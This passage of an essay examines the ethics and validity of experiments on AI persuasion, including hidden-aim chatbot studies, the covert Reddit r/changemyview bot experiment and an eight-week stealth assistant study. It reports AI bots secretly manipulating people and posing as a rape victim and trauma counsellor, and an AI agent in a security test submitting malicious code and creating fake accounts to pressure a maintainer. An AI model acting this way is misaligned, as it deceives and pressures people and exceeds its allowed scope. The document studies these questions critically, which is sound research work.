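Akbulut and colleagues call their experiment "incentive-compatible", an economists' term for a task in which people do best by acting on what they believe or want. If a participant thinks her chosen funds will rise, she should invest her dollar, and if she thinks they will fall, she should keep it. But no replay ever ran in the DeepMind study, so the funds' performance could not affect what anyone earned.

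"Incentive-compatible" is the wrong description, because a reader who knows the term from economics will assume that the payments were real. "Apparent stakes" would be more accurate. The best defence of "incentive-compatible" is that people act on the incentives they believe they have. A participant who was sure that her dollar was at risk would have treated it as carefully as if it had been, which is a good reason to take the data seriously.

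The difference matters because apparent stakes work only on people who believe in them. The finance participants had to pass a quiz on how the investment worked, but they could understand the rules without believing that the researchers would follow them. Thousands of people have now learned in a debriefing that the replay was invented, so the next one may be harder to believe. Researchers who pay out real returns can at least build a reputation for doing so.

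It is also unclear how much harm the investment decision measured. If the three possible outcomes had been equally likely, a dollar invested would have returned about $1.17 on average, so investing was a reasonable choice whichever fund the model had promoted. The result shows that the model made people more willing to invest, but not that it led them to make a bad decision.

The rating questions did not have this problem. Participants divided an openly hypothetical $1,000 between the two funds, and the model clearly changed how they divided it. The invented stakes were also unnecessary for counting manipulative cues, because the conversations ended before participants made any decision about money.

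### The ethics board and the debriefing

Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee supervised the studies. Independent academics chair the committee, which gives participants more protection than a board of employees would. But it is still the company's own board, and the company has an interest in testing its models quickly.

The American Psychological Association allows deception only if no effective alternative to it is feasible. This condition is easy to meet if a review board applies it to a study as a whole, because nobody can measure the effect of a hidden aim while announcing it. But the beta test, the invented market replay and the sources of the cards all seem to fail if the board applies the condition to each deception separately.

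The debriefing was more thorough than many in online research. Participants watched a video, read an explanation and then had to complete a quiz on it. The explanation disclosed, among other things, that nobody had invested their bonus. The debriefing had the most to correct in the policy studies because the policies were real.

King writes that the company is now exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers would have much more to undo when debriefing participants in such tests.

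### Hiding an aim without inventing so much

Three other studies hid an AI's aim from volunteers, but with far fewer false statements. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had four options, one clearly best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

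One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same instructions plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people would prefer a bad option by roughly five to eight. The share preferring it rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the list of tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective.

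This design has better construct validity than Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind model promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky one to others, and neither fund was wrong for everyone. Sabour and colleagues deliberately included bad options. One fitness tracker did not exist, another exceeded the user's budget, and a third had a subscription that became expensive later. Someone who moves towards one of these has been led into a mistake. However, all the choices were hypothetical.

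The researchers told participants that the study was about "personalized AI-assisted decision-making", which was true but left out the most important fact. Some participants still suspected a hidden aim. In the financial situations, 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 28.9% of those whose adviser also had the list of tactics. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% could be chance.

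In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested an AI that had a hidden preference but argued honestly. Fifty professional analysts were asked to work with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of choosing whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of money spent, both of which are defensible.

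For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions also forbade it to falsify data and told it to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four questions of method, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing which final recommendation the agent favoured changed the share who made it by only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, so the agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the choices of method. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated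 the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

This study needed no group without an AI, because the researchers could compare people whose agent favoured one option with people whose agent favoured the other. It also left little to correct afterwards. An analyst may be embarrassed to learn that chance decided most of her method, but she isn't left with a false belief about any real farm. However, the study was small, and according to KIberblick the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

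*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closest to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers had 1,035 people on Prolific choose a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. They gave the model a harmful hidden aim, a helpful one or none, and in half of the conditions they also gave it personal information about the participant. A harmful aim might be to make a lonely person dependent on the chatbot, while a helpful one might be to support that person's independence.

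The researchers then ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation on the conversations. The tools' scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Even the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.

Three of these research teams found, in different ways, that recognisable tactics explain little of an AI's influence. This complicates the first step of the argument for deception, that manipulation works partly through concealment. If false urgency and guilt add little, people may be responding mostly to one-sided arguments, which would also work if people knew the AI's aim. Or they may be responding to an adviser they wrongly assume is neutral, in which case concealment is essential. We can't tell which from these studies.

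### What participants agreed to

The studies differ more in what they misstated than in what they withheld.

| Study | Withheld | Misstated |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | The model's aim and the slant of the cards | The setting, organisations, products, sources and stakes |
| Sabour and colleagues | The adviser's aim | Nothing apparent |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | The agent's preferences and the coin flips | Nothing apparent |
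| Shen and colleagues | The model's aim | Nothing apparent |

Someone who reads that a study is about personalised help with decisions will naturally assume that the AI is trying to help. But in the last three studies, researchers hid an aim and found large effects without inventing a non-profit or a stock market.

Shen and colleagues are the most explicit about consent, writing that they treated their study as "authorized deception". That term normally means that participants agreed in advance to be deceived. But they write in their ethics statement only that participants "were informed of the study procedures and provided consent", and that an ethics board approved the study, which is no substitute for participants' own approval. If the researchers used Prolific's screening question for deceptive studies, participants had at least said that they were comfortable with deception in general,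 though this is weaker than agreeing to deception in the study's own consent form.

The other papers claim less about consent. The main text of the DeepMind paper describes the debriefing but not what participants agreed to at the start. Sabour and colleagues write that they worded their instructions to avoid demand effects "while maintaining ethical transparency". That phrase overstates the transparency, because the instructions left out the adviser's aim. The abstract of the paper by Herdagdelen and colleagues states that the analysts did not know about the agent's assigned preferences, but does not mention whether they had agreed to not being told. The evidence here therefore does not establish that anyone in the four studies consented to being misled, rather than just to a conversation with an AI.

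This is a pity for scientific as well as ethical reasons. If one of the teams had asked half of its participants for advance consent to deception, we would know whether asking changes the results.

### The missing comparison

Suppose 30% of customers choose the Harbour Fund after talking to a neutral chatbot, and 55% do so after talking to one that secretly promotes it. The full 25-point increase might have occurred even if customers had known about the promotion. To find out, the researchers need a third group that talks to the same promoting chatbot and knows it is promoting the fund. If 52% of this group choose Harbour, concealment accounts for 3 of the 25 points, whereas if 33% do, it accounts for 22.

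None of the four studies has a group that was told about the AI's aim. Sabour and colleagues conclude that "hidden objectives are sufficient to drive harm", but no participant in their experiment knew about the objective, so their data show only that an objective is sufficient, not whether hiding it mattered. The DeepMind studies have the same gap because they compare a model with a hidden aim to cards with a hidden slant.

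Comparing participants who became suspicious with the rest would not fill the gap because, as in the old conformity experiments, suspicion was not randomly assigned.

An informed group would also change how I interpret the main result of the Anthropic study. The analysts may have followed the agent because they thought its preferences reflected good judgement, which would be a mistake, since a coin flip determined them. But both options were defensible, so following the agent may just have been a sensible way to save time. If analysts who knew about the coin still followed the agent 80% of the time, I would worry much less about misplaced trust in AI, though perhaps more about how little thought goes into such choices.

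Adding the group is feasible. In an experiment on biased autocomplete, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, researchers warned some of the more than 2,500 participants about the bias beforehand, and those participants' opinions still shifted. Google DeepMind had enough participants to do the same. If they were spread evenly, about 1,100 people talked to each version of the model in each subject. By a rough calculation, telling half of one such group about the aim would have been enough to detect a difference of eight or nine percentage points in the share who invested their bonus.

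Telling half the participants the aim from the start would have reduced the number of people deceived. It would also have helped Google DeepMind decide how to test later models. If the informed group had been persuaded nearly as much as the others, the company could have tested the next version of Gemini openly. If that group had been persuaded much less, the company would have had direct evidence that its tests need a hidden aim, which it now has to assume.

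## Covert tests of AI persuasion in everyday settings

Volunteers who do not know a chatbot's aim still know that researchers are watching them, which may change how they respond. A covert field study avoids this problem but gives participants no chance to refuse. In 2024, one team decided that the realism justified this and secretly tested AI persuaders on Reddit, a large site of discussion forums. In 2026, another team tested hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use, with people who had agreed to take part in research.

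### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the author's mind, even partly, the author publicly awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 of these posts. They did not tell the authors, the forum's volunteer moderators or Reddit.

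Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the others to one of three versions of the AI:

- The generic version saw only the post. It combined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
- The personalised version used the same models but also had the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
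- The community version was a GPT-4o model that the researchers had trained further on replies that had earned deltas.

The AI wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it appeared on the forum, typically about 15 minutes after the post. In the table, regular users are people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and experts are regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that.

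| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 17% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community AI | 9% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Other users, on average | 3% | | |

Some of the replies used invented identities. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators (the CMV Mod Team) listed bots that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that another bot claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A researcher checked every comment, so someone presumably read and approved these claims.

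When prompting the model to guess authors' personal details, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Approval, complaint and withdrawal

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in the reviewed plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

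It is unclear whose experiment it was. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, so it holds the researchers responsible. They have never revealed their names, and one of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025).

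The moderators learned about the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, and complained to the university. The ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the university defended publication, writing that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. On 26 April the moderators themselves told the forum's users about the experiment.

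Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands", according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within days the researchers agreed not to publish. They later apologised more fully and said they had permanently stopped using the data, Research Live reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

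Some research without consent is defensible. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says the risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the loss of consent. She also says researchers should debrief people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They need permission from whoever is responsible for the community, just as they would ask a school before running a study there.

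Hurst said she would have required the moderators' permission, and the moderators have said they would have refused it, so by her standard the experiment should not have taken place. She also thought that an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

The harm to the forum may outlast the harm to any one user. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Her concern is similar to the economists' argument about participant pools, but this pool is a community that people built for their own purposes. The moderators regularly help researchers who ask first, so other researchers would also lose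 out if the moderators became unwilling to help.

Evaluators can involve outsiders without meaning to. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The test was not meant to study persuasion, so a rule that covers only planned experiments on people could easily miss such a case. Any test that gives an AI agent internet access may need to protect people outside the test.

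### What the deltas show

The researchers defended their secrecy by arguing that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". This argument fits the forum they chose poorly, because its rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge the poster's view, so posters knew that the people replying wanted to change their minds. They did not know that an AI had written the reply, that the person behind it was invented, or that they were in a study.

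The researchers did not seek consent mainly because they wanted to conceal the AI, but they did not test whether concealment affected the results. All three versions hid the AI, so the results cannot show how many deltas an openly labelled AI would have earned. The draft also does not compare replies with and without an invented life story, although the effect of such lies is one of the more useful things the experiment could have measured.

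A delta is a rough measure of persuasion. Posters awarded deltas without knowing there was a researcher they might want to please, which is an advantage. But a delta is a public gesture in a forum that values open-mindedness, and it doesn't measure how much a view changed. In an example that the draft reproduces, a poster awards a delta and thanks someone for raising factors he had ignored, which is much less than abandoning his opinion. There was also no follow-up a month later to ask posters what they thought.

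The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, more than half, because someone had since deleted them. If people who did not want to change their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. At worst, if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rates would fall to about 8% for the personalised and generic versions and 4% for the community version. Those rates are still higher than the 3% for other users, though that figure might also fall if it included deleted posts.

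Another problem could have made the AI look less persuasive than it was. The Washington Post reports that 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other users could no longer see their comments. The draft does not mention this. If the published rates include comments that nobody could see, the visible ones did better than those rates suggest.

Some of the other users may also have been bots. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program'*, point out that the researchers did not control for this and may have measured how well one AI persuades another. Bots among the authors would make the success rate meaningless as a measure of human persuasion. The Atlantic notes that the comparison also assumes nobody else was using AI to improve their arguments. If others were, they would probably have raised the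 3% baseline and made the experimental AI's lead look smaller.

An AI developer also cannot tell from the two most successful versions whether any one of the models used is dangerously persuasive, because they combined models from three companies. Deltas from people who had asked for counterarguments are not nearly enough to support the draft's claim that the personalised version was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk.

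### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied a different kind of covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, emailed almost five million registered voters in three American states, and persuaded 4,423 of them to sign up. After participants had used the assistant for about a month, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

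- In the stealth group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two.
- The open-conversation group used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.
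- The control group used the unmodified assistant and then chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% range from about zero to 0.069), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

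Participants had agreed to little, though to more than Reddit's users had. The consent form, as the researchers describe it, covered the length of the study, the pay, the instructions for getting started and possible exposure to persuasive information. A careful reader might have expected political messages somewhere in the study, but would have had little reason to expect them from the assistant planning her holiday. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. The paper does not mention a debriefing.

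The lack of any mention of debriefing is more worrying in the pilot study. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the assistant to tell about half of the participants that social media benefits mental health, without volunteering any harms. The rest got a balanced account. Eight weeks later, the first group still agreed slightly less than the second that scientists consider social media harmful. One good safeguard was to tell the assistant to drop the argument if a user showed any sign of distress.

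### Why the tenfold gap does not measure concealment

The two groups in the main experiment differed in much more than whether the aim was hidden, so their results don't show that hidden persuasion is weak and open persuasion strong. The table also includes the pilot and an estimate for only those participants in the stealth group to whom the assistant argued its side.

| Test | Who chose the topic | Was the aim hidden? | Effect in standard deviations |
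|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth assistant, everyone assigned to it | Participants | Yes | 0.034 |
| Stealth assistant, only people it reached | Participants | Yes | 0.068 |
| Pilot on social media | Researchers | Yes | 0.17 |
| Open conversation | Researchers | No, it argued plainly | 0.36 |

The stealth assistant could argue only when its topic, basic income, came up, and for 40% of the group it never came up, despite the researchers' efforts. They had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they paid people to hold ten conversations a week. When only a third of the group had encountered the topic after five weeks, they added an economics story and suggested questions to the home page. In the open conversation, the researchers assigned the topic, so exposure was forced.

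The effect on people the assistant did reach was 0.068, so failure to reach people explains a factor of about two in the difference. The open conversation was still about five times as effective, probably partly because it was longer. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People who were likely to often raise suitable topics had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people who seldom did, but their opinions moved no further, which suggests that brief mentions do little even when repeated.

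Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while people in the stealth group might have heard the assistant's argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded over a month as much as the AI's did in the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

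The remaining factor of five therefore reflects length, delay and possibly demand effects. Concealing the bias could also have made the assistant more or less persuasive, but there is no way to tell whether it did. To isolate the effect of concealment, the researchers would have needed another group that used the same biased assistant for eight weeks and knew about its bias.

The pilot better shows how well an assistant with a hidden aim can persuade people once they are discussing the relevant topic. The assistant hid its aim in both studies, but the effect in the pilot was five times that of the stealth assistant in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the topics differed and the pilot's comparison group received a balanced account, while the main experiment's received none. Still, it suggests that the stealth assistant failed mainly because it had few chances to argue at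 length.

Users of the stealth assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its assistant argue more forcefully would probably persuade more people but would risk losing customers. Participants were warned about persuasive information when they signed up. Real customers would not be, so they might notice less.

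### Are unethical tests more realistic?

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the Reddit experiment was more realistic because it was unethical. The persuasion that people fear most, such as an AI helping someone to seize power, would also involve lies and targets who had not consented. An evaluator who makes the AI behave well and tells everyone what it is doing therefore tests a milder kind of persuasion than the kind people fear.

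Linch supports this by comparing the Reddit result with a test by OpenAI. OpenAI had models reply to r/changemyview posts and paid contractors to rate the arguments, so it did not experiment on the forum's users. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in that test. Linch puts its Reddit result at the 98th percentile, more than a standard deviation higher, and takes the gap as a sign that ordinary tests don't bring out a model's full persuasive ability.

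The two percentiles measure different things. The generic version, which mixed three models, reached the 98th percentile. The only version based on GPT-4o alone reached the 89th, and it had extra training on successful replies. If the measures were otherwise comparable, the gap between the 78th and 89th percentiles would be less than half a standard deviation.

The OpenAI and Reddit results are not otherwise comparable, because OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments about other people's opinions, while the Reddit users who wrote the posts decided whether a reply had changed their own. The Reddit system also chose the best of 16 drafts. The Reddit researchers ranked each version of their system by its average success against the averages of individual users, whereas OpenAI, from Linch's description, seems to have ranked arguments against other arguments.

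This last difference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose everyone on a forum writes some good arguments and some bad ones, and people's averages are fairly similar. A reply from a chatbot that is slightly better than most people will often be less persuasive than a random human argument, because some human arguments are excellent. But over hundreds of replies, the chatbot's average could be higher than almost everyone's. A chatbot that was equally persuasive in both tests could therefore rank at the 78th percentile when compared with individual arguments and at the 98th when its average is compared with other people's averages.

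Linch finds the percentile less interesting than how easily the models lied. The lies are a real finding but weak evidence of how often the models would lie on their own initiative, because the tournament published only one draft in 16 and may have favoured vivid personal stories. The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that testing a lying AI does not require unwitting participants.

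The argument from realism therefore applies only to what consent necessarily changes, people's knowledge that they are in a study. Neither Linch's comparison nor the Reddit experiment shows how much that knowledge matters. The eight-week study partly avoids the problem, since someone who has used an assistant for months probably doesn't think about the consent form every time she asks it for a recipe.

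### Do open tests overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson about realism. They argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an argument. They cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

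Simon (2026) makes a similar argument about attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He argues that getting people to talk to an AI is much harder than changing their minds in a conversation they are paid to have. He cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest for a technology that does so well in experiments.

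Linch agrees with much of this. Linch calls the Reddit experiment more realistic, but gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world than to experiments. Linch guesses that current AI is more persuasive than an average person and less persuasive than an average professional persuader.

The people in experiments may be part of the reason. When Velez and colleagues tested their two models on Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Among the registered voters in the main study, an open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The conversations may have differed in other ways, but a developer that recruits only on Prolific should consider that its participants could be easier to persuade, or more eager to help, than the public.

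These are good reasons not to treat a laboratory result as a forecast, but weaker reasons to dismiss it as a measure of capability, because how persuasive a model is in conversation does not depend on how many people have that conversation. A small average effect can also matter. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect the size of theirs could matter in a close election, and their assistant was instructed to be restrained.

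The shortage of openings is also mostly a problem for political persuasion. Users of a general assistant may go weeks without mentioning the economy, but a customer who opens a bank's savings chatbot wants to ask where to put her money. The chatbot can promote the Harbour Fund in its first reply and continue for as long as she keeps reading. An experiment in which people have to discuss savings is therefore fairly close to ordinary use of such a chatbot, and the tiny effect of the stealth assistant is little reassurance about how persuasive the chatbot would be.

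## Designs that replace deception, and what each one loses

Several designs fall between telling participants everything and testing them in secret. They are relevant to the last step of the argument for deception, that no open design can recover the missing measurement. Researchers who accept Cooper's conditions have to consider these designs before deceiving anyone.

Some deceptions need no substitute. Rahwan and colleagues found that giving participants a false purpose for a study did not change how honestly they behaved, so studies using a similar task could omit the cover story.

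### Advance consent to deception

The American Psychological Association's rules let psychologists hide that a study involves deception, so people who object to deception get no chance to decline. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that debriefing cannot make up for this, just as compensating someone for an injury does not undo the violation of their rights. They propose asking participants in advance to consent to being deceived, which they call authorised deception. The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that valid results require this, and that they will explain it at the end. Because participants cannot check the hidden part themselves, the form also states that an independent ethics committee has checked that it describes the major risks and benefits accurately.

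In a test of the savings chatbot, a participant would know that the researchers had misdescribed something, but not that it was the chatbot's aim. She might try to work out what it was. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, which consulted potential participants about such a trial, predicts that participants would guess in this way and warns that the effect on the results would be unpredictable.

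Martin and Katz tested the worry in 2010 in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*. They told 40 people, mostly students, that the study was about a painkilling cream, which was really a moisturiser. Half the participants also read the warning that Miller and colleagues recommend and heard the experimenter repeat it. The experimenter put the supposed painkiller on one patch of skin and the same moisturiser, labelled as a control, on another, then heated both. In the early rounds, the researchers secretly used less heat under the "painkiller" so that it seemed to work. In the last round, they heated both patches equally, and any remaining difference in pain was the placebo effect.

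The placebo effect was 1.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had read the warning, and 1.40 among those who had not. Martin and Katz conclude that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect, but 40 people are too few to show this. By a rough calculation, the warning could have lowered the effect by as much as 1.6 points or raised it by as much as 0.9. Reliably detecting a halving of the effect would have required about 120 people in each group.

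The participants' own accounts are more informative. Of the 20 people who read the warning, 17 wondered what the researchers had misdescribed. But this hardly helped them find the actual deception, since nine of them wondered whether the cream was a real drug, compared with seven of the 20 who had no warning. Nobody declined to take part after reading the warning, although in such a small group this is compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 14%.

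Participants also tended to approve of whichever procedure they had experienced, so their satisfaction is a weak guide to which one is better. Thirteen of those who read the warning clearly preferred to have known, while only three of the others wished they had known.

Miller and colleagues describe two older experiments in which warning participants about deception made little or no difference. In 1974 Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks, which never came, and told some of them beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception. The warning made no difference to their anxiety, pulse or breathing. In 1986 Wiener and Erker had 68 students judge who was responsible in a real rape case, after telling half of them the wrong verdict. Half of the students had read that they might be deliberately misinformed, but the verdict influenced warned and unwarned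 students about equally. If the students were evenly divided, each of the four groups had only 17 people. Miller and colleagues also point out that psychology students may expect deception without any warning, which would hide a warning's effect. The same may be true of people on Prolific who have agreed to deceptive studies in general.

Persuasion tests are probably more sensitive to the warning than these experiments were. Few people would guess that a researcher was secretly adjusting the heat, but participants in a chatbot study would suspect the chatbot first. Those who guess correctly are in much the same position as the people Orchinik and Rand warned, who were about half as easy to persuade.

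A developer could settle the question by randomly giving half of its participants the warning. If opinion changes vary as much as they did in Shen and colleagues' study (a standard deviation of about 22 points), the developer would need about 850 people per group to detect a three-point loss. Google DeepMind has already run larger studies.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, objects that a general warning tells participants too little about what they are agreeing to. He suggests naming the subject of the deception. Poker players, for example, agree to be bluffed about their opponents' cards, but not to have an opponent hide an extra card in a sleeve. For the savings chatbot, the form could read, "We may mislead you about the adviser's instructions, but the funds, the fees and your payment are exactly as described." This would reassure participants that their bonus is real,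 which a general warning might make them doubt. But it also directs their suspicion at the adviser, which makes the test more like an open one.

Researchers have used several wordings, and the weaker ones tell participants very little. *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, an experiment on how expectations affect mental performance, warned people only that their information might be incomplete. The consent form used by Shen and colleagues states that "we will not describe all study details up front", which tells participants that information will be withheld but not that they may be misled.

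| What participants read | Study | Result compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists occasionally use deception | Holmes and Bennett | No difference in anxiety, pulse or breathing |
| Their information might be incomplete | *Mental Training for Better Achievement* | No comparison reported |
| The researchers will not give every detail at the start | Shen and colleagues | No comparison reported |
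| The researchers may deliberately misinform them | Wiener and Erker | No difference among 68 students |
| The researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study | Martin and Katz | No clear difference among 40 people |
| The researchers may mislead them about one named subject only | Proposed by Um | Untested |

### Asking a similar group beforehand

Researchers can also describe the whole study, including the deception, to people from the participant pool who will not take part, and ask whether they would accept it. If nearly all of them would, the researchers run the study without warning the participants. The participants know no more than they would in an ordinary deceptive study, so this design loses no validity.

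Consulting other people about the deception gives up the participants' own consent. Um argues that respecting a person's autonomy means asking her, even if she would refuse for reasons that most people find unreasonable. Suppose 95% of the people consulted would accept a test of the savings chatbot. In a study with 2,000 participants, about 100 would then have refused if asked, and the researchers could not tell which. The people consulted may also mispredict their reactions, because imagining a deception is different from discovering that you have been deceived.

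Consulting a group similar to the participants is more useful for finding out what people object to. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that different aspects of a study may raise ethical, religious or personal concerns for different people, and that researchers may have no satisfactory way to discover these without discussing the details. A developer might learn that people do not mind a chatbot that secretly favours one option but resent an invented bonus, and drop the bonus. The Reddit researchers could have described their plan to users of another forum before a bot posed as a trauma counsellor. Such consultation takes little effort and is worth doing to improve a study that also asks its participants for consent, but it is a weak replacement for that consent.

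### Stating the odds

In an ordinary drug trial, patients know that they will receive either the drug or a placebo, but not which. Um recommends this kind of either-or disclosure because it hides the fact that matters from patients without causing them to believe anything false. An evaluator can do the same by telling participants that some advisers have a hidden aim, but not which ones.

Medical trials have the same drawback. Patients in a trial doubt whether they are taking a real drug, which they would not do in normal treatment. Miller and colleagues note that studies in which patients think they know what they are taking are closer to normal treatment for this reason. Likewise, a chatbot test in which participants are told the odds measures persuasion among people who have some doubt about their adviser.

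Economists have a more elaborate version, the conditional information lottery. *Control Without Deception* (Bardsley, 2001) introduced it as a way to control what participants see other people do without lying to them. In the 2018 survey, it was the most popular option among economists who suggested alternatives to disguised actors or computers.

Bardsley and Sausgruber, in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, used the lottery to find out why people give more to a common fund when others give more. Each member of a group of six had ten tokens to keep or contribute, and every token contributed earned half a token for each member. To separate returning a favour from imitation, the researchers needed people to see what a second group had given, since that group's generosity could not benefit them. They also needed unusual combinations, such as a generous group next to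 a stingy one, which might not arise in thousands of ordinary sessions.

Bardsley and Sausgruber gave each participant 13 tasks. In one task, the contributions on the screen came from the other people in the session, and only this task determined everyone's pay. The researchers had made up the other players' contributions in the remaining 12. A deceptive researcher would have presented these as real, but Bardsley and Sausgruber explained the setup at the start, without saying which task was the real one.

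Participants still have a reason to take every task seriously. If E₁(x₁) stands for what choice x₁ would earn if the first task were the real one, and so on, a participant's expected pay is:

**(1/13) × [E₁(x₁) + E₂(x₂) + … + E₁₃(x₁₃)]**

Each choice affects the participant's payoff only if its task is real, so she does best by making each one as if that task were certainly real.

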